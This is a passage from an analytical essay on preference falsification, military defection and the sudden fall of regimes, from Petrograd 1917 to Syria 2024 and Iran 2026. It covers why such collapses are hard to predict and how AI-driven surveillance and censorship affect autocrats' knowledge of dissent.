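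Soldiers have strong reasons to falsify their preferences. They live together under orders, and an army treats as mutiny talk that would only annoy a civilian's employer. They also have to guess who will win. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, model a coup much as Lukyanov and Makhmudova model an attack on a regime, except that participants are penalized only if the attempt fails. Each therefore joins only if success seems likely enough to justify the risk.

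A soldier facing a crowd may also be punished for defending the old regime if the revolt wins. And he can desert, which carries a smaller penalty than mutiny if the regime survives. Suppose he would gain 2 from joining a successful revolt, lose 10 by joining a failed one, lose 8 by fighting for a regime that falls, and lose 2 by deserting from a regime that survives, with no gain or loss otherwise. He does best to stay loyal if he thinks the regime's chance of falling is below 20 percent, to desert if it is between 20 and 80 percent, and to join the revolt if it is above 80 percent. If he privately hates the regime and would gain 10 from joining a successful revolt, the threshold for joining drops to about 44 percent. Even then he won't be the first to mutiny unless he already thinks the regime is in serious trouble. An army of such men may fall apart through desertion well before any of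 them change sides.

Kuran notes that in Petrograd in 1917 the regiments that normally protected the Tsar were at the front, and that their replacements were mostly new recruits, who had less training and whose mood was closer to that of the civilians. Everybody knew the soldiers were unhappy, but they always had been, and nobody could tell who would revolt first. The revolutionary factions concentrated on winning over the troops instead of arming the crowds.

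On Sunday 26 February 1917, troops in Petrograd shot dozens of demonstrators on orders. That night soldiers of the Volynsky regiment, some of whom had done the shooting, decided not to fire on demonstrators again. In the morning they killed one of their officers and went to the neighbouring barracks to bring out other regiments. They could expect execution if the revolt failed, so they had a strong reason to spread it. By evening the government had lost control of the garrison, and within days the senior generals were advising the Tsar to abdicate.

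The army in Beijing also hesitated at first in 1989. After the Chinese government declared martial law on 20 May, residents surrounded the troops entering the city, argued with them and brought them food. The troops withdrew to the outskirts. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead his men against the protesters, and a military court later sent him to prison. The party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, also opposed martial law. Anyone who saw only those few days might have expected the regime to fall, as Russia's had in Petrograd.

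China's leaders had two weeks to recover after General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the Beijing protesters in May 1989. They removed Xu, pushed aside the party leader, Zhao Ziyang, and brought in units from many parts of the country, so that no single commander could stop the operation by refusing. Officers kept their men away from the crowds and told them they were facing a counter-revolutionary riot. On the night of 3 June the army fought its way to Tiananmen Square with tanks and live ammunition. Estimates of the death toll range from the government's figure of a few hundred to several thousand. In Petrograd in 1917, mutineers had persuaded other barracks to join them within hours, but Xu's refusal did not spread. Russia's army was also exhausted by war and its Tsar was away from the capital, while Deng Xiaoping, who headed China's military commission, had the loyalty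 of most senior officers.

The comparison supports an old view, mentioned by Kuran, that a revolution needs a divided ruling class. Plato held that dissension or defeat in war had to weaken the rulers first. Gordon Tullock observed in 1987 that horrendously inefficient regimes, such as those in Albania and North Korea, survive as long as their elites stay united. Albania's communists lost power within five years, while North Korea's have kept it. However, unity is easier to identify after the event, and the Chinese leadership did not look at all united in late May 1989.

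### Two rulers who fell and two who stayed

The 2011 uprising and the long war that followed had already exposed most of the opposition in Syria to President Bashar al-Assad, whose father's personality cult Wedeen had studied. Few people believed the official result of the 2021 election, which gave Assad 95 percent of the vote. But in 2024 it was still hidden how few of his soldiers would fight for him. On 27 November an alliance led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west. It took Aleppo within days and Hama on 5 December, and on 8 December rebels entered Damascus and Assad fled to Russia.

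As each city fell, soldiers in the next had more reason to think that nobody else would hold out. Badly paid conscripts took off their uniforms and went home, and the 50 percent pay rise that Assad decreed on 4 December didn't stop them. The rebels encouraged desertion by promising safety to soldiers who gave up their weapons. Assad's foreign backers were also unable or unwilling to rescue him again. Russia was fighting in Ukraine and offered only limited air support. Israel had just badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had helped to save Assad a decade earlier, and Iran withdrew its personnel as the front collapsed. Kuran's mechanism seems to have worked inside the army, but only after an armed attack had set it off. Most of the crowds in the squares of Damascus came after the regime had gone.

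In Bangladesh, Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina won a fourth consecutive term in January 2024, in an election that the main opposition party boycotted. Her opponents had held large public rallies, but it was less clear how many people outside the opposition parties would take to the streets, and whether the army would protect her. The unrest began with student protests against a quota that reserved 30 percent of government jobs for descendants of veterans of the 1971 independence war. In mid-July police and supporters of the ruling party attacked the students, and video showed police shooting an unarmed student, Abu Sayed, as he stood with his arms spread. The Supreme Court cut the quota to 5 percent on 21 July, but by then many people cared more about the killings. UN investigators later estimated that up to 1,400 people had died between mid-July and 5 August.

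In Bangladesh in 2024, the army changed the outcome when it refused to keep shooting. The army chief, Waker-uz-Zaman, was related by marriage to the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, and had held the post for only six weeks. He met his officers on 3 August, and after another day of killing he let Hasina know that his soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. On 5 August vast crowds marched on her residence, and she escaped by helicopter to India. India, which had been her closest ally, gave her refuge but did not try to keep her in power. The army also had a stake in UN peacekeeping missions, on which many of its soldiers earn well. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said later that his office had warned the army it could lose that role if it took part in a crackdown.

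Before the Belarusian election of August 2020, President Alexander Lukashenko's real support was hard to judge because his government restricted independent polling. A joke that only 3 percent of Belarusians backed him appeared on walls and T-shirts. Long queues to sign nomination papers for his rivals were the first public sign of how many people opposed him. The official count gave him 80 percent of the vote and his main challenger, Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, 10 percent. More than a million people had registered with an online platform called Golos, which compared photographs of ballots with the official tallies and found fraud. Crowds of perhaps 100,000 or more protested in Minsk on successive Sundays. On 17 August workers at a state factory shouted "Leave!" at Lukashenko as he spoke to them, much as the crowd in Bucharest had turned on Ceauşescu.

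Ceauşescu fell the day after his disastrous speech, but Lukashenko survived his. Some state television staff went on strike, several diplomats resigned and a few policemen filmed themselves throwing away their uniforms, but no whole unit refused its orders. In late August 2020 Russian President Vladimir Putin announced that he had formed a police reserve he could send if necessary, and in September he promised a loan of $1.5 billion. Putin did not have to send the police, because the announcement alone gave Belarusian officers reason to think Lukashenko would win. The authorities had detained more than 30,000 people by the end of the year, and they jailed or exiled the leading opponents. In January 2025 Lukashenko claimed 87 percent of the vote in another election.

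Many Iranians had stopped hiding their opposition before the latest wave of protest. In 2022 the death of Mahsa Amini, whom the morality police had detained over her headscarf, set off months of demonstrations, in which human rights groups counted about 500 deaths. In an online survey that December by GAMAAN, a research group in the Netherlands, about 80 percent of respondents in Iran rejected the Islamic Republic, although they had volunteered and were not a random sample. On 28 December 2025 Tehran shopkeepers closed their shops over the currency's collapse, and protests spread across the country. They grew sharply on 8 January, after Reza Pahlavi, the son of the last Shah, called people out. The government cut off the internet, and over two nights its forces killed thousands of people. The government admitted to 3,117 deaths, and the US-based monitoring group HRANA later counted about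 7,000.

No significant part of the army or of the Revolutionary Guards, the separate force that exists to defend the Islamic Republic, changed sides. In February 1979, however, the Shah's commanders had declared the army neutral, which ended the monarchy's resistance. Foreign hostility to Iran's rulers in 2026 did little to help the protesters. US President Donald Trump promised them support, but none arrived while they were in the streets. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a bombing campaign that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Senior clerics chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him, and neither a mutiny nor a mass uprising followed before the ceasefire in April. Fear of bombs may have kept people indoors, and some opponents of the regime may have disliked the attackers more. Either way, public opposition and the death of its leader did not bring the government down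 while its armed forces stayed united.

### The record of mass campaigns

Two falls and two survivals are too few to show how often open opposition succeeds. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, is the best-known attempt to count. It covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to remove a government or end foreign rule. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53 percent succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Their main explanation is that nonviolent movements attract more people from more parts of society, including relatives and neighbours of the security forces, which makes those forces more likely to defect.

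Chenoweth also noticed that every campaign in the data in which at least 3.5 percent of the population actively took part at its peak had succeeded. Activists turned this into a rule, but in a 2020 paper Chenoweth pointed to exceptions, notably Bahrain, where the 2011 uprising failed even though a much larger share of the population joined it. Saudi Arabia and its neighbours sent troops to help the Bahraini king. His own security forces came largely from the Sunni minority and from abroad, while most protesters were Shia, so few of the armed men had relatives in the crowd.

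Campaigns have become less successful since the original study. In a 2020 article, Chenoweth found that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns and only about 8 percent of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Chenoweth suggests that movements rely too much on marches and too little on mass noncompliance, such as general strikes, boycotts and refusals to obey particular laws. Marches show how many people are opposed, but strikes also deprive the ruler of money and services. Belarus fits this explanation, since strikes in its state factories faded within weeks. In Iran, women who ignored the headscarf law weakened it more lastingly than the 2022 marches did. So many went bareheaded in the cities that the government postponed a stricter law in December 2024. But ignoring a law can change how people live without threatening the ruler's hold on power.

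All these counts have a selection problem because, as Cantoni and colleagues point out, scholars usually study movements after they have grown large and successful. Suppose 200 movements begin and the police break up half of them before they reach a thousand people. If 53 of the remaining 100 succeed, the measured success rate would be 53 percent, although only 26.5 percent of all the movements succeeded. People may also choose nonviolence where they already expect the police to be restrained, so some of its apparent advantage may come from facing weaker or milder governments.

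The link between defection and success is uncertain for a similar reason. Soldiers desert rulers who are losing, as the calculation of the imagined soldier suggests, so defections may be partly a symptom of a regime's collapse. Coup success rates are also hard to interpret. According to Baker and colleagues, coup attempts have become less frequent, but the share that succeed has stayed fairly stable. Plotters who expect to fail may be giving up before they start, in which case the success rate is a poor measure of how strong the surviving governments are. To learn whether defections cause success, a researcher would need to study soldiers who changed sides for reasons unconnected with the strength of the protest, and such cases are rare.

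### When false support breaks and when it lasts

Falsified support is most likely to collapse suddenly when the people who enforce it are falsifying too. A government can keep a hostile population quiet for decades with a loyal police force, but conscripts share the population's grievances and have parents and friends in the crowd. Rulers who know this build separate, well-paid forces, such as Iran's Revolutionary Guards and the Belarusian riot police, and choose recruits for their convictions or background. These forces can be expensive and may fight poorly against a foreign army, but their members are much less likely to be obeying only because everyone around them does.

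Enforcers' prospects after a change of government matter as much as their opinions. Bangladesh's generals could expect to keep their army, and the army chief, Waker-uz-Zaman, announced the plan for an interim government himself. Syrian conscripts could go home. Belarusian officers who had beaten prisoners and Iranian commanders responsible for thousands of deaths had reason to expect a trial or worse. An opposition can sometimes weaken a regime by offering such men an amnesty, though the offer has to be credible and the victims may not forgive it. Killings may disgust soldiers who have not yet fired, as in Petrograd, but they tie those who have fired more closely to the ruler.

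A regime that depends on a foreign protector can lose that support because of events unrelated to domestic opinion. Moscow helped to save Lukashenko in 2020 and failed to save Assad in 2024, and the main difference was how much help it could spare. Regimes also need time to respond. The Romanian and Syrian regimes lost their defenders faster than they could replace them, while the Chinese leadership had two weeks to rotate its troops, and Iran's government cut communications before people in one city could see how many had come out in another. The Leipzig protest of 9 October 1989 might have ended differently if East Berlin had sent firm orders and outside troops in time.

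When an uprising fails, many people who showed their opposition start hiding it again. *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation* (2024) simulates protesters who are told they have failed about four times in five, and who seldom come to see a failure as a success. In that scenario, 79 percent ended up inactive but inclined towards radical action if something triggered them. We can't infer from a simulation how many Belarusians or Iranians are in this state. But if many are, both countries may now hold more concealed opposition than before the protests, even though their governments look stronger.

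Opposition that survives a crushed uprising may still have no way to start a cascade. The uprising shows the police who the boldest people are, and they go to prison or leave the country. Hundreds of thousands of Belarusians have left since 2020. Without these people, who have the lowest thresholds for joining a protest, a population can stay quiet while remaining as hostile as ever, much as Granovetter's hypothetical crowd did without the person who would have rioted second. Unless the government can automate enough of the work, it still needs police to make arrests and soldiers to back them up. They will obey for as long as they expect their colleagues to obey, and the ruler cannot be sure how long that will be.

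## Can a sudden collapse be predicted?

Outsiders know even less than a ruler does about how long his soldiers will obey him. In "The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises" (*American Journal of Sociology*, May 1995), Kuran argued that they will never know enough to forecast his fall. Social scientists can identify countries where the risk of revolution is higher, but major uprisings will keep surprising them. In *The Logic of Revolutions*, Kuran and Romero (2019) say this is because nobody can observe what decides whether a person will join a protest, and because each person's choice depends on the choices of others.

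Even an honest poll can fail to predict a collapse when people's decisions to protest depend on one another and their thresholds for joining are hidden. Forecasters could cope with either problem alone. If people decided independently, a pollster who misjudged them by 2 points would be wrong about turnout by 2 points. If everyone's threshold were visible, anybody could work out the result with Granovetter's rule. But suppose 5 percent of a country is already protesting and thresholds are hidden. The movement will grow if 5.5 percent of people are willing to protest when 5 percent already are, and shrink if only 4.5 percent are. A survey of 2,000 people who all knew their thresholds and stated them truthfully would have a margin of error of about one point either way, so it couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart.

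### The 1995 debate

The journal printed replies in the same issue. In one, the sociologist Randall Collins said that he had predicted the Soviet collapse. He presented a paper in 1980 on the coming decline of the Russian empire and published it in his 1986 book *Weberian Sociological Theory*. His theory relied on geography and resources rather than on what Soviet citizens thought. It holds that large, rich states with enemies on few sides tend to expand, while states surrounded by enemies, or with more territory than they have the resources to defend, tend to break up. The Soviet Union faced hostile powers in Europe and, after its quarrel with China, in Asia too, and it had fewer resources than the alliance against it.

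Some of Collins's colleagues were unsure how much credit he deserved. Sanderson (1995), writing on a sociologists' mailing list, confirmed that the forecast was genuine but thought it might have been luck. Another post, *Dear wsnetters*, suggested that readers who checked Collins's writings from before 1990 might question how much he had predicted. It is reasonable to suspect luck, because several people forecast the end of the Soviet Union for quite different reasons. The dissident Andrei Amalrik expected a war with China to destroy it in the 1980s. In 1976 the French demographer Emmanuel Todd inferred its decline from rising infant mortality. The historian Hélène Carrère d'Encausse based her forecast on the growing Muslim population of Central Asia, but the Central Asian republics were among the last to leave.

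Even if Collins had the right reasons, his forecast had a margin of decades. Someone who believed it in 1986 would have avoided making Moscow a fifty-year loan, but could not have used it to predict the Leipzig protests of October 1989. Collins could therefore be right that the empire would collapse, and Kuran right that the timing of the uprisings could not be predicted.

The historical sociologist Charles Tilly doubted that revolutions follow a general law. In *European Revolutions* (1993) he compared them to traffic jams, which vary in form and arise from ordinary traffic for many reasons, rather than to solar eclipses, which recur on a precise schedule. He wanted scholars to look for mechanisms that recur in different combinations, which was also the aim of his later work with Doug McAdam and Sidney Tarrow, described in *Mechanisms of contention reconsidered* (2010). A mechanism such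 as a cascade may explain how one revolution unfolded without helping anyone predict where the next will happen.

Edgar Kiser commented on all three papers in "What Can Sociological Theories Predict?". Four years earlier, he and Michael Hechter had defended general theories in sociology and argued that a good explanation must include an explicit account of individuals' motives. Kuran does well by this standard because he specifies what each person gains from integrity and from reputation, so other scholars can work out what should happen in a country he never studied.

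The sociologist Jack Goldstone went further than Collins in a book chapter that same year, arguing that scholars could and should have foreseen the revolutions of 1989 to 1991. Chazel (2003), in *De la question de l'imprévisibilité des révolutions*, sets out the three conditions Goldstone thought they should have watched for:

- The state is losing its control over resources and its ability to make people obey.
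- Elites are turning away from the state and competing fiercely with one another.
- A large part of the population is ready to join a protest.

Chazel accepts that a country that acquires all three of Goldstone's conditions is moving towards a revolutionary situation, but he doesn't think this is enough for a rigorous forecast, because nobody can tell whether people will mobilise. The third condition is also close to what a forecaster is trying to find out, and it is hard to see because people hide their opposition.

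Chazel concludes that sociologists should explain revolutions without trying to predict them. Kurzman sees a difficulty with this in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, because explaining a revolution by certain causes implies that someone who had recognised those causes at the time would have expected it. Kuran can accept this implication, because he thinks an observer who knew everyone's threshold could have predicted the revolutions of 1989. Kurzman doubts that people had settled thresholds to know.

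### Could any evidence refute the theory?

Critics can object that Kuran's theory is impossible to refute. If a country is calm, people may be content or hiding their opposition. If it erupts, a supporter of the theory can conclude that the opposition had been hidden. Kuran's claim that revolutions will keep surprising people could at least be refuted if somebody repeatedly predicted them shortly before they happened. But continued surprises are weak evidence for hidden opposition, because other causes also produce them.

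One such cause is rulers' efforts to save themselves. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders who see trouble coming usually act first. They liberalise if they mainly fear a mass uprising, and purge their supporters if they mainly fear a coup. Suppose 100 rulers face serious threats, 80 of them visible and 20 hidden. If rulers defeat nine in ten of the visible threats but only one in five of the hidden ones, eight fall to visible threats and 16 to hidden ones. Two-thirds of the falls are then surprises, although most of the threats were visible. This would happen even if the hidden threats were plots among a few officers and ordinary citizens had never concealed their views.

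Nepal shows that a government can fall suddenly even where people already complain openly. In September 2025 its government blocked 26 social media platforms. Young people protested, police killed 19 of them on 8 September, and the prime minister resigned the next day. Nepalis had voted in competitive elections and criticised their politicians for years, so their dissatisfaction was already public and only their readiness to act was hidden.

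Kuran's theory needs evidence that fits it better than it fits these rivals. Four of its implications could turn out to be false.

| Subject | What the theory implies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Who changes sides first | Among people in equal danger, those who most dislike the regime | Mild critics regularly come out before fierce ones |
| Private surveys before a fall | Many people already reject the regime in answers they believe are secret | Most people sincerely support it until the crowds appear |
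| Turnout | Very little for a long time, then accelerating growth that levels off | Protest rises gradually, in step with grievances |
| What people say and do afterwards | They admit surprise, exaggerate their earlier opposition, and vote against the old rulers in secret | They say they expected it, or vote the old rulers back in |

Moderates began the Egyptian protests of 2011, which counts against the simple version of Kuran's theory, in which the fiercest critics protest first. His defenders can answer that the fiercest critics ran greater risks. That answer is fair if somebody measured the danger to each group before the protests, but if his defenders estimate it afterwards from who joined when, the theory can fit any order of joining.

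The survey evidence is better, since the East German youth surveys recorded widespread rejection of the ruling party months before the marches. But the Russian survey experiments show that private support can instead fall only after people hear that others have deserted the ruler.

Turnout is a weaker test. Chazel reports that Norman Braun fitted a threshold model to the Leipzig demonstrations in 1994, but the model could apply only while the crowds were growing. Braun warned that a good fit did not show that thresholds were enough to explain the growth. Lohmann's account would also produce a curve that steepens and then flattens, as would the spread of a rumour or an infectious disease. Chazel adds that a count of marchers does not show changes in what they want. In Leipzig the slogan "We are the people" gave way to "We are one people", a call for unification, and the demands had begun to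 shift before the makeup of the crowd had changed much.

Elections held soon after a regime falls are the best test of whether it faced hidden opposition, and the results are mixed. East Germans and Poles voted heavily against their old rulers. But in Bulgaria the renamed Communist Party won the first free election, in June 1990, with 47 percent of the vote and a majority of seats. The party's own leaders had removed the long-time dictator, Todor Zhivkov, the previous November, when public protest was still small. Some Bulgarians may have voted for the party because they feared losing their jobs or pensions, but the result is hard to reconcile with a large hidden majority that wanted it gone. Hidden opposition therefore explains the Bulgarian case less well than the East German one, which shows that evidence can count against the theory.

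Kuran's model would be easier to test if he had specified it more fully. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) describes computer simulations of the model, used to find out when cascades become more or less likely. To get the program to run, its designers had to make his formulation more precise. Each choice they made lets defenders of the model blame the program when a prediction fails, unless everyone agreed on the choices beforehand.

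### The surprise of 2011

Tunisia's president fled on 14 January 2011, four weeks after Bouazizi set himself on fire. Two days later Egypt's foreign minister dismissed as nonsense the idea that the unrest would spread to his country. On 25 January, the first day of mass protest in Cairo, US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said the United States assessed Egypt's government as stable. President Hosni Mubarak resigned 17 days later.

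Kuran (2011) wrote *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* for Project Syndicate on 2 February, after Tunisia's ruler had gone and Mubarak had promised not to stand again. He argued that unforeseen uprisings are possible wherever repression keeps people from expressing their political preferences openly, not only in the Arab world. Two days later, Appel's *Why Revolutions Appear Out Of Nowhere* (2011) reprinted the summary of Kuran's 1989 paper for readers following the events in Cairo. Cascade models became one of the most popular ways to discuss the uprisings, according to *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012).

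Kuran's condition applied to far too many countries to serve as a forecast. Nearly every Arab government restricted dissent in 2011, but only the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen lost power within about a year. Libya's ruler fell after a war in which NATO bombed his forces. All eight Arab monarchies survived, including several that allowed very little criticism, and Kuran's model does not distinguish monarchies from republics.

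Specialists on the region also missed the uprisings. The political scientist Gregory Gause admitted in *Foreign Affairs* that summer that he and his colleagues had concentrated on explaining why Arab dictatorships lasted. They had overestimated how firmly armies would stand by their presidents. A perfect survey of civilians would not have corrected this mistake, because it was more about soldiers than public opinion.

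### What statistical models can pick out

The best-known forecasting model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded group of academics. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone and colleagues reported that it distinguished, two years in advance and with more than 80 percent accuracy, countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable. It used four facts about each country: type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring states, and whether the state discriminated against minorities. Type of regime mattered most. Partial democracies divided into hostile factions had by far the highest risk, while full autocracies had a relatively low risk.

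This record is less useful for Kuran's question than it sounds. Goldstone and colleagues counted civil wars, mass killings and moves away from democracy as instability. They did not try to forecast the peaceful fall of a dictatorship followed by free elections, as in East Germany.

A model that is 80 percent accurate also produces many false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose five of 160 countries will become unstable. A model that correctly classifies 80 percent of both groups will identify four of the five, but it will also flag 31 of the 155 that stay stable, so about one warning in nine will be right. A foreign ministry could still use the list to decide where to station more analysts.

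Better data on the same kinds of facts may not help much. In Ethan (not Bruce) Bueno de Mesquita's model of revolutionary violence, the same society can be in either of two equilibria, one where revolution is possible and conditions such as the economy affect how many people mobilise, and one where there will certainly be no revolution. Statistics on poverty or infant mortality can't show which equilibrium a country is in.

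### Fragility and dates

Engineers can judge that a structure is weak without predicting when it will collapse. *Large predictions in history* (2013) gives the example of a steel cable rated for 90,000 pounds that might have a 40 percent chance of failing under 120,000. Similarly, a forecaster might judge that each of ten regimes has a 10 percent chance of falling in any year. If she is right and the risks are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will fall this year. Each regime also has a 35 percent chance of surviving the decade, so one survivor wouldn't prove her wrong. Testing her judgement requires comparing many such forecasts with what happened, including in years when no regime fell.

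People rarely keep records of such predictions, and they remember the successful ones. In 1996 the commander of US forces in Korea, General Gary Luck, told Congress that North Korea would disintegrate and that the only question was how and when. Thirty years later the Kim family still rules it. Kuran has also made forecasts without dates. He told Mounk in 2024 that a charismatic opposition leader could have beaten President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey by a landslide, and that this was just a matter of time. Mounk reminded him that after the 2016 American election Kuran had raised the possibility of a cascade towards the right, which Mounk thought had not happened.

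Before Assad fell in December 2024, several governments apparently expected him to stay in power. The Arab League readmitted Syria in May 2023, and Italy named an ambassador to Damascus in July 2024. These governments knew he was unpopular and his country poor, but he had survived thirteen years of war, which they took as a sign of strength.

Madagascar's president, Andry Rajoelina, was easier to recognise as vulnerable. A mutiny by an army unit had helped bring him to power in 2009, and anyone listing countries at risk of a coup would have taken that into account. In October 2025, after more than two weeks of protests that began over water and power cuts, the same unit turned against him and seized power. A good analyst could have put Madagascar near the top of such a list for years without being able to predict that the takeover would come in 2025 rather than 2022 or 2028.

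Warnings improve once people start to protest openly. The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* disputes the common belief that the agency missed the Soviet collapse. In April 1991, its Soviet analysts warned that hardliners might try to seize power, as they did in August. But much of the opposition was already public when the analysts gave this warning, since the Baltic republics had declared independence and miners had gone on strike. EMBERS, an automated system, began forecasting unrest in ten Latin American countries in November 2012 and predicted both the rise and the decline of Brazil's protests in June 2013. It scanned news, blogs and Twitter, where Brazilians could discuss their plans openly. Where people are afraid to do that, the same software would have far less to scan until crowds were already in the streets.

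## What does AI do to a ruler's knowledge of dissent and power to contain it?

A ruler's software can scan far more than EMBERS did, because a state can read messages, payments, travel records and street-camera images as well as public posts. Machines can go through all of it, which the Stasi's 91,000 staff could not do. In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that dictatorships' habit of concentrating information in one place, their main handicap in the twentieth century, might become their decisive advantage. If he is right, a government could find opposition while it is still hidden, and cascades would seldom take it by surprise.

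### What software can learn from people who watch their words

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argued that AI is more likely to mislead autocrats than democratic leaders. Officials distort the figures their careers depend on, and software trained on those figures repeats the distortion. *Juking the Stats* traces such distortion in China, where the leadership uses economic statistics as an easy way to check on local officials, who therefore have a reason to inflate them. Democracies have biased software too, but journalists, courts and political opponents can point out the errors, which fewer people dare to do in an autocracy.

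Such a system could give a ruler a false picture of dissent. Suppose 100 discontented people in a town each write one hostile post a week. In the first week the software detects 80 of the posts, and the police call in the people who wrote them. Half of those 80 people stop posting, and the other half switch to puns that the software can't detect. The 20 people whose posts it missed carry on as before. In the second week the software finds nothing, so the ruler's report shows that hostile posts have fallen from 80 to none, although all 100 people are still discontented and 60 are still posting complaints. If engineers then retrain the software on the second week's posts and label everything it let through as harmless, it will become worse at spotting puns.

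Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, calls the arguments he made with others "plausibility claims", but he thinks a test by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student in political science, gives them firmer support. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Twitter-like Chinese platform, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge how politically sensitive a post is. His abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), describes a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", in which the software censored less accurately the more censorship and repression there had already been. Training it on more Chinese posts barely helped, because they had the same gaps. Training it on Chinese-language Twitter posts, which covered similar subjects without a censor, helped significantly.

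In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) point out that writing from free countries improves the tools of repression, while censorship and propaganda affect the output of AI built in democracies.

Yang's result may be partly out of date, because today's large language models train on text from much of the internet. A censor who starts from one probably already has the outside material that helped in Yang's test. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports that Chinese users still invent homophones, euphemisms and cultural references faster than the censors' data can cover them. Protesters can also avoid words entirely. In November 2022, after a fire killed ten people in the locked-down city of Urumqi, crowds in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper, which everyone there understood but which had no words for a filter to detect.

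Yang tested how well software censors posts, which is easier than working out what someone privately wants. But people can also falsify their words more easily than the rest of their behaviour. A man who posts patriotic slogans may have software for getting round internet blocks, a friend in prison for protesting, and a phone that was near last year's demonstration. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that digital surveillance, which can record such details, solves the ruler's problem of not knowing who opposes him. Xu and Yang can both be right, because fear distorts what people post more than it distorts whom they meet and where they go. People can still make their meetings and movements harder to track by leaving their phones at home.

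Nobody outside these governments has published a test of a system's guesses about individuals against how those people would vote in a secret ballot. Even perfect guesses would not reveal people's thresholds, meaning how many others must act before they join in, which many people don't know themselves. But a ruler may not need to predict a cascade if he can find the few people who would start it. In Granovetter's crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, arresting the person with a threshold of 1 leaves a single rioter. A real country has many people with low thresholds, and Macy and Evtushenko's simulations suggest that ordinary people's rash acts can replace missing instigators. The police would therefore have to keep making arrests.

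### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI helps a government contain dissent comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper combines about three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 protests, demands and threats that an automated database drew from news reports between 2014 and 2020. Of the contracts, 28,023 were between facial recognition firms and police or other security bodies. One from August 2018 required a firm to supply a police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang with a system covering at least 30 million people.

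Police bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, roughly a city and its surroundings, was one standard deviation higher, their purchases were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, and the effect faded later. Since something else, such as economic growth, might drive both unrest and purchases, the researchers also estimated the effect using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. That estimate was higher, between 0.35 and 0.38.

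It was harder to test whether the purchases worked, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues compared how strongly protest responded to favourable weather in places with more and less police AI. Each additional standard deviation of accumulated AI contracts weakened the response by about a quarter. A similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras combined weakened it by half or more, while cameras alone had no clear effect. AI that hospitals, schools and banks bought didn't significantly weaken it either, which counts against the idea that protest was simply less common in richer or better-run places.

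The estimate of a quarter is not very precise. In two of the four versions of the calculation, it is statistically significant only at the weaker 10 percent level. The researchers found that past unrest, police hiring and local leaders' career ambitions did not explain it, but some other feature of the places that bought the most AI might. Weather also mainly affects protests that people would skip on a bad day, and those may be the easiest to deter. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

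They measured protest, not opinion, so people in these places may dislike the authorities as much as ever. Kuran's model shows how cameras could keep them at home. Take again the woman who wants everything the opposition wants and the man with a private preference of 0.8, whose thresholds are 20 and 60 percent. Both gain something from each increase in the opposition's size, partly because it is safer to protest in a large crowd. If k is the size of that gain, which was 1 in the original example, then a person with private preference x has the threshold

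S = (4.4 − 4x) / (1 + k)

Suppose facial recognition lets the police pick people out of a crowd and so halves k. Her threshold rises from 20 to 27 percent, and his from 60 to 80. If k fell to zero, her threshold would be 40 percent and he would never join. Cameras therefore deter lukewarm opponents most, and a cascade needs those people in its later stages. But k probably wouldn't fall to zero, because a crowd also offers company and a sense of importance, which cameras don't take away.

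Surveillance cameras did not stop crowds from gathering with blank sheets of paper in China in 2022. Participants later told journalists that the police had traced them through their phones and cameras and questioned them one at a time at home. The protesters still got much of what they wanted, since the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions within two weeks.

### Control that people don't notice

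In Xu's theory, a ruler who can identify his opponents can arrest them and spend less on buying off everyone else. Xu tracked Chinese counties before and after they installed digital surveillance systems and compared them with counties that had not yet done so. After installation, counties spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. If Xu is right, surveillance can deepen private discontent while making it harder to express. The country would then look calmer than before, but the government would face more opposition if its surveillance failed.

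China's social credit system restricts the services available to people with poor records, which lets officials punish people without arresting them. Xu (2022) reports that local governments have commonly used it against journalists and protesters.

Surveillance of this kind may also provoke less anger than the Stasi's informers did. Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022) summarises a talk in which Xu compared the two experimentally. Both deterred people from taking part in politics, but he concluded that digital surveillance could spread quickly without much resistance because it is less intrusive. Similarly, according to *Authoritarian Data Politics in Singapore* (2026), censorship that works through fear has to be visible, while slowing access to information or burying it under friendly material doesn't have to be, and so is less likely to cause a backlash.

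Hidden censorship of this sort doesn't produce preference falsification in Kuran's sense, which requires people to feel pressure. If a woman posts an honest complaint and the platform quietly shows it to nobody, she has hidden nothing, but she may conclude from the lack of replies that few people agree with her. She might then doubt her own judgement, like the residents of the silent street in the theory of information cascades. A ruler who controls people this way isolates critics but leads few people to lie, so a list experiment would find no gap between what those critics say and what they think.

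### Can a chatbot change what people privately want?

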